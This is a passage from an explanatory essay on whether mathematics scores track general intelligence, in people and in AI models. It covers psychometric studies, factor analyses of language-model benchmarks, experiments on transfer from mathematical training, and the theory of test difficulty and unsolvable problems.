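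School grades show a similar pattern. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* (Gygi, Hagmann-von Arx and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis which found that intelligence correlated 0.42 with grades in mathematics and science and 0.36 with grades in languages. In the paper's own sample of 54 Swiss children, one of the four tests correlated 0.43 with later grades in mathematics and 0.44 with those in languages. Another meta-analysis (Zaboski, 2018) found that g explained an average of 54% of the variance across all areas of school achievement.

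In people, then, mathematics is at least as good a proxy for general intelligence as other school subjects, and usually slightly better. But its lead over reading is so small that these correlations give almost as much reason to measure a mind by its reading comprehension. Psychologists use a varied set of tests because it measures general intelligence better than any single subject does.

### Children in the top 1%

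The claim that mathematical achievement is a proxy for general intelligence is often about extraordinary achievement, but school examinations cover the ordinary range of ability. The closest human evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Julian Stanley started the study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and planned to run it for 50 years. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five groups with more than 5,000 participants in total.

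Most of the participants were about 12 years old when the researchers found them. The researchers invited children who had scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests to join a talent search and take the SAT, an American university admissions test meant for people about five years older (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). The school tests were too easy to distinguish between these children, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores, so the researchers could select the top 1% for their age.

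*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, followed up two of the groups about four decades later. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together, the participants had 681 patents and had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles. Some of these careers have little to do with mathematics, which suggests that the SAT measured more than mathematical talent.

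Differences in scores within the top 1% were also related to later achievement. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls for 20 years and found that scores at 13 helped predict who would earn a doctorate, a high income, a patent or tenure at a leading university. To test whether the scores only predicted who would stay in education longest, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared people with the same level of degree. Higher early scores still went with more patents and scientific publications.

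The study is weaker evidence for a single scale of ability. Park (2007) compared each participant's mathematical and verbal scores in a sample of 1,569 males and 840 females. The balance between the two scores at age 12 helped predict whether people's creative achievements 25 years later would be in science and technology or in the humanities. If mathematics measured only general ability, that balance wouldn't matter. The researchers also developed special teaching for gifted children, so some of the later success may be due to the opportunities that a high score brought.

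### Restriction of range

A correlation that is strong in the whole population can be weak within a selected group, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Height helps in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all very tall, it is a poor guide to who scores the most points.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let $x$ be a person's mathematics score and $y$ their general ability, both scaled so that the standard deviation is 1 in the whole population. If their correlation is $r$, then

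$$y = rx + e$$

where $e$ stands for everything about general ability that the mathematics score does not predict, and has variance $1 - r^2$. Now keep only people in a narrow band of mathematics scores, so that the standard deviation of $x$ falls from 1 to $u$. The part of $y$ that depends on mathematics shrinks to a variance of $r^2u^2$, while the variance of $e$ stays the same. The correlation within the group is therefore

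$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $u = 0.5$, the correlation falls to about 0.44, and mathematics accounts for 19% of the variance in general ability instead of 49%. For the top 1% of a bell-shaped distribution, $u$ is about 0.31, which gives a correlation of 0.29 and a share below 9%. A correlation of that size can still show up clearly in a study of thousands of people, but it is little help in comparing two individuals. A prize-winning mathematician is very probably more able in general than a person picked at random, but not reliably more able than another mathematician in the same department.

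GL Education found much weaker correlations among students who took the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification that tends to attract stronger pupils. The correlation between the reasoning test and mathematics grades was only 0.32 at standard level and 0.21 at higher level. The company attributes this partly to the narrower range of ability, but other things must have lowered the correlation as well. For the formula to turn 0.78 into 0.32, the standard-level group would need a $u$ of about 0.27, which is narrower than the top 1%, yet its average score was 106, only slightly above the national average of 100. The examinations were also different, and there were only 744 students across all subjects.

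Abilities may also actually be more separate in very able people, a hypothesis that Deary (1996) discusses. If so, the formula understates how much the correlation weakens in this group.

Other traits also matter in selected groups. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed up 714 people who had been graduate students in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at top American universities in 1992. Those who had become leaders in their fields 25 years later differed from the rest in their interests, values, personality and the number of hours they were willing to work.

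### Whether learning mathematics improves other reasoning

None of these correlations shows that learning mathematics makes people better at anything else, because able pupils may be more likely to choose mathematics and to do well in it. But many people have long believed that mathematics trains the mind, and Bubeck's view that school mathematics forces students to think logically is a version of that belief.

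The American psychologist Edward Thorndike was one of the first to test such beliefs. In 1901 he and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles. They became much better at judging those rectangles but improved far less on other shapes and sizes. Thorndike later gave intelligence tests to more than 8,000 high-school pupils at the beginning and end of a year, and compared the gains of those who had studied different subjects. The choice of subjects made little difference. The pupils who started with the highest scores gained the most, so a subject that attracted such pupils could easily seem to have made them clever.

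In 2013, Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis looked for a more specific effect. They tested how English sixth-form students reasoned about "if" statements before and after a year of studying either mathematics or English literature. Given the rule "if it is Tuesday, the library is closed", it is a mistake to conclude from a closed library that today is Tuesday. The mathematics students became better at rejecting such mistakes, but also less willing to accept the valid inference that if the library is open, today is not Tuesday. Studying mathematics seemed to change how they reasoned without making them more logical in every respect.

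Peng and colleagues found more encouraging results in younger children. Among pupils with the same initial fluid intelligence, those who were better at mathematics tended to have higher fluid intelligence one to three years later, with a correlation of 0.24. But this figure comes from only seven studies, none of which can rule out a common cause, such as a good school. The correlation for reading was 0.21, so mathematics had no clear advantage.

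Mathematics can be a good proxy for general intelligence in people even if studying it does little or nothing for their other work. If the same underlying ability helps with both, a mathematics score will reflect that ability. The proxy fails when someone can raise the score a lot without raising the ability.

### From people to machines

People can specialize in mathematics only to a limited extent. They have similar brains, go through similar stages of childhood, and mostly study a range of subjects at school. Even the most dedicated mathematics student has to spend part of each day talking, reading and dealing with other people. AI developers who train a model against a verifier do not face these limits.

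Suppose a mathematics score is the sum of general ability and the effect of specialised practice, and that the two are unrelated. If general ability has a standard deviation of 1 and practice has one of 0.75, the score's correlation with general ability is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2}} = 0.8$$

If practice varies much more among machines than among people, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation falls to about 0.45, even though general ability contributes as much to each score as before.

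Machines also have different limits from people. Intelligence tests often ask people to repeat a string of digits from memory, because people who remember more digits tend to do better on other mental tasks. A phone can store millions of digits without being generally intelligent. Carrying out a long chain of reasoning without a mistake might likewise be hard for people but easy for machines.

On the other hand, many AI models use similar designs and learn from much of the same text, and a developer with more money can improve a model at almost everything at once. These shared causes could produce a g factor among AI models even if the human one has unrelated origins. Researchers have begun to look for it by running factor analyses on the models' scores.

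## Whether mathematical scores track other abilities in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor among AI models by analyzing their benchmark scores as they would pupils' test scores. If mathematics benchmarks load heavily on that factor, a model's mathematics score is a good guide to its other scores. But a correlation across existing models can't show how much learning mathematics improves other abilities. To measure that, researchers need to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on other tasks.

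### How to find a general factor in a table of scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a common method, principal component analysis. It works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
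3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. This is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive and similar, it is close to a plain average, and people usually read it as general capability.
5. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component, and further components follow in the same way.

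Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so $K$ benchmarks have a total variance of $K$. If the first component has a variance of $\lambda_1$, its share of the total is $\lambda_1/K$. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, that share is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Five unrelated benchmarks would give a share of only 20%. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, the share would be 76%.

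Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component of these scores had a variance of 4.50, or 90% of the total, and the benchmarks' weights on it were all between 0.44 and 0.46. Multiplying a benchmark's weight by $\sqrt{4.5}$ gives its correlation with the component, which is about 0.95 for MATH, the contest mathematics benchmark. The other four benchmarks had similar correlations, so mathematics tracked the component about as closely as the other subjects did.

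Other researchers prefer factor analysis, the method behind the human g factor. It separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each, while a principal component mixes them. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

### What the analyses found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word of a text). The three factors were substantially correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension also had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size.

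Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests and found a single general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that this factor explained 65.6% of the variance and that the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought the models showed achievement, in the sense of accumulated knowledge, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence.

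Most of the newer analyses also find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from different developers under the same conditions. Because they share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their scores had been collected separately. The research organisation Epoch AI used its own collection of scores for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3.

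| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variance | Weights or correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Weights of 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | Average correlation of 0.79 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Loadings all above 0.76 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onward | About half | Mathematics 0.19 to 0.28, other main benchmarks 0.22 to 0.30 |

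Zhu's 96 "models" include the same model at different reasoning settings, and the twelve benchmarks have no category for pure mathematics. Epoch AI's analysis is more informative about how closely mathematics tracks general capability. A mock version of the AIME had a weight of 0.28, the easier tiers of FrontierMath (a set of very hard problems) had 0.25, and its hardest tier had 0.19, the lowest of the twelve main benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had the highest weight, 0.30. Mathematics was thus a good indicator of general capability, but the science test was slightly better. The hardest FrontierMath tier may have had a low weight because nearly all models then scored close to zero on it, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

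In people, the g factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in test scores. Most of the figures for AI models are well above that, so a single number summarises a model's benchmark scores better than it does a person's test scores.

### Where mathematics parts from other skills

Epoch AI also examined the second component, whose largest positive weights were for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, such as doing office work (0.42) or operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). The hardest tier of FrontierMath had a weight of −0.26, and two vision tests also had negative weights. Models that did better at agentic work than their general capability would predict tended to do worse than predicted at very hard mathematics.

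The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and thought it probably reflected Anthropic's priorities. The component was only borderline significant, meaning it was barely larger than one would expect from random data. Epoch AI had also filled gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it was. The pattern may not hold for later models.

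Krakauer's second component separated two kinds of mathematics. School arithmetic (0.62) and programming (0.34) had positive loadings, while contest mathematics (−0.43) and graduate-level science (−0.56) had negative ones. A model that was unusually good at long school arithmetic problems for its general level was not unusually good at contest problems. A "mathematics score" can therefore mean quite different things depending on the test.

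He also removed the first component and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he took as a sign that general capability hides specialisation. But much of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. Removing the first component subtracts something close to each model's average, so a model that is above that average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks of similar weight, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlation of 0.59 that remained between contest mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative.

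*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed more than 4,000 open models' answers to the individual questions in six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best described the answers. Bigger models did better on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. The factor specific to contest mathematics had little reliable connection with size. It depended more on the final stages of training and was lower, for example, in models with the chat training that makes them more agreeable to talk to. Two models can therefore have the same mathematics score for different reasons, one because it is more capable in general and the other because its developer chose training that suits mathematics.

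The difference matters most among the highest-ranked models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

### Release dates, budgets and shared targets

A strong general factor can appear even if no underlying ability connects the benchmarks. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks both rise with a model's release date, and that each also has a part of its own which is unrelated to the other. If the shared trend has a standard deviation of 20 points and the separate parts have one of 8 points, the correlation between the benchmarks is

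$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 8^2} \approx 0.86$$

Among models released in the same month, the trend disappears and the correlation is zero. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, are a real example of the problem. They run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated each model's expected score on each benchmark from its release date and kept only the difference between that and the actual score. The share of the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. In Zhu's factor analysis, a similar adjustment lowered the share of the first factor from 74.5% by about 15 percentage points. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and according to Zhu, the average correlation between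 questions or tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor is therefore partly a result of mixing old and new models, but most of it remains after these adjustments.

Adjusting for release dates may remove real progress from the trend because, as Zhu points out, newer models really are better. It also doesn't account for differences in budget between models released on the same day.

Krakauer also analysed three periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next few months, and 64% from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. A real decline would mean that mathematics is becoming a worse guide to other abilities. But the periods included only 8, 7 and 4 models respectively. Scores for four models can easily line up or diverge by chance, and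 Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar tables of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability separately.

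Epoch AI thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the money companies spend on specialised training data, since they would need less of that data if every skill improved together. But companies might also buy it because training on it improves many other skills.

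The number of factors depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide which factors to keep, and on the tests they choose. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, used a more generous rule to analyse 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, found eight factors. No statistical method can find an ability that none of the tests requires, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to collections of benchmarks that don't cover the full range of relevant abilities.

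### Training models on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came closer to a direct test of transfer. They used three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science questions, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each benchmark they divided the change in score by the original score. Let $\Delta R_{\text{math}}$ be the average of these relative gains in mathematics, and $\Delta R_g$ the average in another group $g$. The Transferability Index is

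$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

If a model's mathematics scores double (a gain of 100%) and its scores in another group rise by 20%, the index for that group is 20. A negative index means the model became better at mathematics but worse at the other tasks.

They first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. But the models also differed in other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They started with one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and one set of mathematical problems. One copy of the model imitated solutions written by a larger model. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received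 a reward when the final answer was correct. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Type of task | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and ended with nearly equal scores. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the copy that had imitated solutions lost more than half its score (an index of −41.2), while the other improved (an index of 29.3).

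This result complicates the objection that training against a verifier makes mathematics scores a poor guide to general ability, because the method whose benefits spread in this experiment was the one that used a verifier. Huan and colleagues suggest that this method changes the model less than imitation does. It mostly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

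The positive transfer was uneven, however. Most of the 29.3 comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, on which the score rose from the original model's 10% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be less than 5. The index for other reasoning depends even more on a single planning test, ACPBench. The published scores imply an index of about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the figures fall to about 15 and zero. A base model may also score very badly because it doesn't answer in the expected form, so some of these large gains may come from learning that form.

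*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching mathematics to AI models, using 5 mathematical benchmarks and 8 general reasoning benchmarks that included logic puzzles, science questions and common sense. Three methods trained the model to imitate examples, which were either short solutions, long solutions, or questions and answers from science and engineering. The fourth continued the model's original training with large amounts of mathematical text, and the fifth used reinforcement learning.

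Training on short solutions transferred worst to other abilities. It raised one model's score on school mathematics from 40.7% to 72.4%, but the model's scores fell on 6 of the 8 general benchmarks. Training on mathematical text transferred better. One model improved on 6 of the 8 benchmarks, and its average across all eight rose by about 2 points, while its score on contest mathematics rose by 16 points. A second model trained on mathematical text improved on only 4 of the benchmarks.

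Long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, had a different effect. After a model called LIMO was trained on only 817 of them, its score rose by 10.2% on GPQA and by 11.8% on LogiQA, a test of logic, relative to its previous scores. It also began to write longer answers to questions outside mathematics. So few examples can hardly have taught it much science or logic. It probably already had the knowledge and learned to spend longer using it. Reinforcement learning also improved both mathematics and general reasoning. These results partly support Bubeck's hope that the ability to sustain a long argument carries over to other fields, at least for questions with definite answers.

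*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment on whether a model learns more from problems on the same topic or from problems it can solve in the same way. The experiment combined two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with two approaches.

The first approach is to find something that never changes. For example, if a chessboard loses two opposite corners, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the two corners have the same colour. The second approach, double counting, is to count the same things in two ways. If you add up how many hands each guest at a party has shaken, the total is twice the number of handshakes, so it must be even.

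Goudarzi and colleagues used each of four groups of 500 problems in turn as the test, and trained five small models on problems with either the same approach and a different topic, or the same topic and a different approach. Training on the same approach gave better results in all 20 pairings of model and test, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 800 problems and different topics and approaches, the advantage was 14.3 points. The problems on the same topic looked more like the test problems but helped less, and made one model worse.

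All of these problems were mathematical, so the experiment is not direct evidence about law or medicine. But if the same rule holds outside mathematics, training should help most with work that uses the same kinds of argument. A model that has learned to look for quantities that never change might get better at finding faults in a program, but there is little reason to expect better advice about a family quarrel. Thorndike found something similar in people, whose skill at judging rectangles carried over only weakly to other shapes.

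### Strange intelligence and the dispute over an IQ for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Any overall score therefore depends on the weights chosen, and equally reasonable weights could produce a different ranking.

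The weight given to each task can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in operating a computer, while model B scores 70 and 65. If the two tasks count equally, A leads by 70 to 67.5. If computer use counts for 60% of the total, B leads by 67 to 66. A third model that scored 95 and 80 would beat both under any weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By this argument, neither a ridiculous mistake nor an excellent result on one kind of test, such as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, shows whether a model has broad ability.

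The essay *There is no IQ for AI* applies a similar idea to debates about safety. It objects to talking as if AI had a hidden IQ that keeps rising past one threshold after another. In reply, a reader cited an analysis of 1,232 models in which one factor accounted for 85% of the variance, about twice as much as in people. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* gives a reason to expect such results. The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT both use language to pose their questions, so a model that does well on one will unsurprisingly do well on the other. Tests that are very different, such as the written and physical parts of an imaginary test of football ability, are more interesting cases.

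The factor results count against the strongest version of both arguments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but the correlations are strong among today's language models and benchmarks. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything researchers test, so the weight given to each ability hardly matters when comparing them. It does matter when comparing close competitors, such as the Claude and OpenAI models that Epoch AI's second component separated.

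But the analyses also leave out the systems that would best support the sceptics. They include only models with scores on many benchmarks (at least eight in Epoch AI's case), which excludes programs that can only play Go or prove theorems in Lean. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks that can be set on a computer, and they omit much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel count as intelligence, such as grasping an object or reading someone's mood. The factor therefore describes only some AI systems on some kinds of task.

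A reader of *Contra Alexander* suggests another reason for caution, that AI systems have no g factor apart from the amount of computation that goes into them. The reader attributes the human g factor largely to people having roughly the same architecture. The data only partly fit the claim about computation. The studies of 29, 591 and 1,232 models found correlations of about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, between the main factor and model size, so size would explain at most half of the differences between models on that factor. But size is only one part of the amount of computation, so these figures don't settle the question.

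Even a strong general factor would not give AI models an IQ in the usual sense. An IQ score places a person within a population whose average is set at 100, and AI models have no natural population to be compared with. If developers released a thousand weak models, every existing model would move up relative to the average without improving.

### How well mathematics would have predicted the rest

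Epoch AI's correlations allow a rough estimate. The median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 within a category. Suppose scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who guesses the average for every model will typically be off by 20 points. With a correlation of 0.68, knowing the score on a test from another category reduces the error to

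$$20 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.68^2} \approx 15$$

points. This is useful, but it leaves most of the error in place.

How well a model's contest mathematics score predicts its score on another test depends on the other test. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between contest mathematics and graduate-level science was 0.86, even after he removed the effect of release dates. A correlation that high would cut a prediction error of 20 points to about 10. The weakest correlation with contest mathematics, 0.42, was for WinoGrande, which tests the common sense needed to work out what a pronoun refers to. A correlation of 0.42 would cut the same error only to about 18 points.

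A few varied tests predict a model's other scores much better than one test does. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a program that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from its existing ones. The program accounts for the model's overall ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and two further patterns in which models do better on some benchmarks than on others. With five benchmarks, it predicted the rest of a model's published scores to within about 4 points. The five covered science, expert knowledge, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles, and none was devoted to mathematics. A cheaper set, with an error of about 4.6 points, included two mathematics tests alongside science, general knowledge and programming. Zhu also found that several factors predicted benchmark scores better than one, though the improvement was small,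 at about 4% of the variance.

These predictions also depend on the new model resembling the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods of predicting a model's benchmark score from a small sample of the benchmark's questions. All of them became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to develop the method, and few then beat a simple average. Predicting one subject from another is probably harder. A model that proves a famous theorem is far outside the range of the models that produced these correlations, so its other scores could be much higher or lower than its mathematics would suggest.

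## The range of difficulty in mathematics

A mathematics score can't separate systems that all get nearly everything right, however well it predicts other abilities. The no-ceiling claim is that examiners will never run into this limit, because mathematics has problems of every difficulty and no hardest level. The claim needs problems of every difficulty because a test that jumped from questions every system solves to questions none can solve would have no ceiling but would give every system the same score.

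### Why a test needs hard questions

Item response theory, a branch of educational statistics, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a system with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

so the chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. Here is how two systems would do on three kinds of question:

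| Difficulty of the questions | System with ability 4 | System with ability 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 15 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

On the easiest questions, the systems differ by less than two percentage points, which could well be luck. At difficulty 5 the gap is 46 points, and ten such questions separate the systems about as reliably as 450 of the easiest ones. At difficulty 15 both systems fail almost every time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives the general rule that a question is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

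Many benchmarks have had too few very difficult questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 12 models' answers to 11 benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. By the formula above, a model with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1.

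Gaps in difficulty below a benchmark's hardest questions can do as much harm as a low ceiling. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, rescale difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and look for the largest gap, the widest stretch with no questions. If a benchmark has questions only at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its largest gap is 0.6 wide. A model could go from failing to solving everything between 0.35 and 0.85 without its score changing. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement no wider than the largest gap can stay invisible however often researchers repeat the test. They found large gaps in many of the 25 benchmarks they studied. Adding three rewritten questions to a benchmark shrank its three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%.

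Researchers estimate a question's difficulty, $b$, from which systems get it right. If no system has solved a problem, any sufficiently large value of $b$ fits the evidence. The famous open problems therefore have no specific difficulty estimates, and mathematicians have to rank them by judgement.

### From school arithmetic to the Millennium Prize Problems

Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* quotes the arithmetic question below from a benchmark for schoolchildren. The contest and olympiad problems come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed the research problem in an interview with Epoch AI.

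| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Ali has one class with room for 120 pupils. John has two classes, each with an eighth of that capacity. How many pupils is there room for in total? |
| School contest | Rotate the curve $y = x^2 - 4$ by 60° anticlockwise about the origin. Where does it cross the original curve in the lower right quarter of the plane? |
| Olympiad | Cupcakes stand in a circle. Each of $n$ guests gives every cupcake a score of zero or more, and could divide the circle into $n$ runs of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that guest. Prove that one can hand out whole cupcakes so that every guest gets at least 1 by their own scoring. |
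| Research | Is there a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have the symmetry group M23? |
| Millennium Prize Problem | Can a fluid that starts out calm reach infinite speed, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, with nothing pushing it from outside? |

The answer to the first question is 150, and a child who knows fractions can find it in a few steps. The contest problem requires the student to choose among several familiar methods. The olympiad problem requires a proof, and Epoch AI attributes the difficulty of such problems to abstraction, creativity and the number of steps. Epoch AI uses a rough scale from 1, an easy word problem, to 10, the hardest problem ever set in a school contest. AIME problems range from 2 to 6, and problems from the main olympiads range from 7 to 9.

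Contestants at least know that a fairly short solution exists and that school methods are enough to find it, while researchers have no such guarantee. The research problem in the table concerns the ways to rearrange the roots of a polynomial so that every equation between them with rational coefficients stays true. For $x^2 - 2$, one can swap the two roots, $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$. M23 is a particular collection of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects, and when Litt gave the interview, nobody knew whether any polynomial had M23 as its full set of allowed rearrangements.

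These levels overlap. Litt thought that the first open problems AI systems solved were about as hard as easy or medium-difficulty olympiad problems, so an open problem isn't necessarily difficult.

Mathematicians can often fill a gap between levels of difficulty by weakening a hard problem. This does not always work, because a continuous range of statements can have nearly all its difficulty concentrated in one or two places. For example, the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Replacing 1/2 with a larger number $c$ weakens the statement, and at $c = 1$ it is an old and fairly easy result. But nobody proved it for any $c$ below 1 until OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, and the proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

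### Why there is no hardest problem

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, then it can neither prove nor refute some statement about whole numbers. Gödel constructed a statement $G$ that amounts to "$G$ has no proof in this system". A proof of $G$ would make $G$ false, so if the system proves only true statements, it can't prove $G$, and $G$ is true. Adding $G$ as an axiom produces a larger system with an unprovable statement of its own. The theorem shows that no such list of axioms is enough for all of arithmetic, but it doesn't show that provable problems come in every difficulty, which a test of intelligence would need.

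In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. An AI model is also a program, so if it never answers such questions wrongly, there must be some it can never answer. This comes close to proving the no-ceiling claim as literally stated, that every model fails on some mathematical problems. But examiners can use such a problem to compare systems only if another system can solve it and someone can verify the solution.

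Busy Beaver numbers turn Turing's result into a series of problems. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its next step depends on the symbol it is reading and on which of a fixed number of states it is in. $BB(n)$ is the largest number of steps that a machine with $n$ states and two symbols can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. If a program could calculate $BB(n)$ for every $n$, it could also decide whether any given two-symbol machine stops when started on a blank tape, by running a machine with $n$ states for $BB(n)$ steps. No program can decide this for every machine, so none can calculate $BB(n)$ for every $n$.

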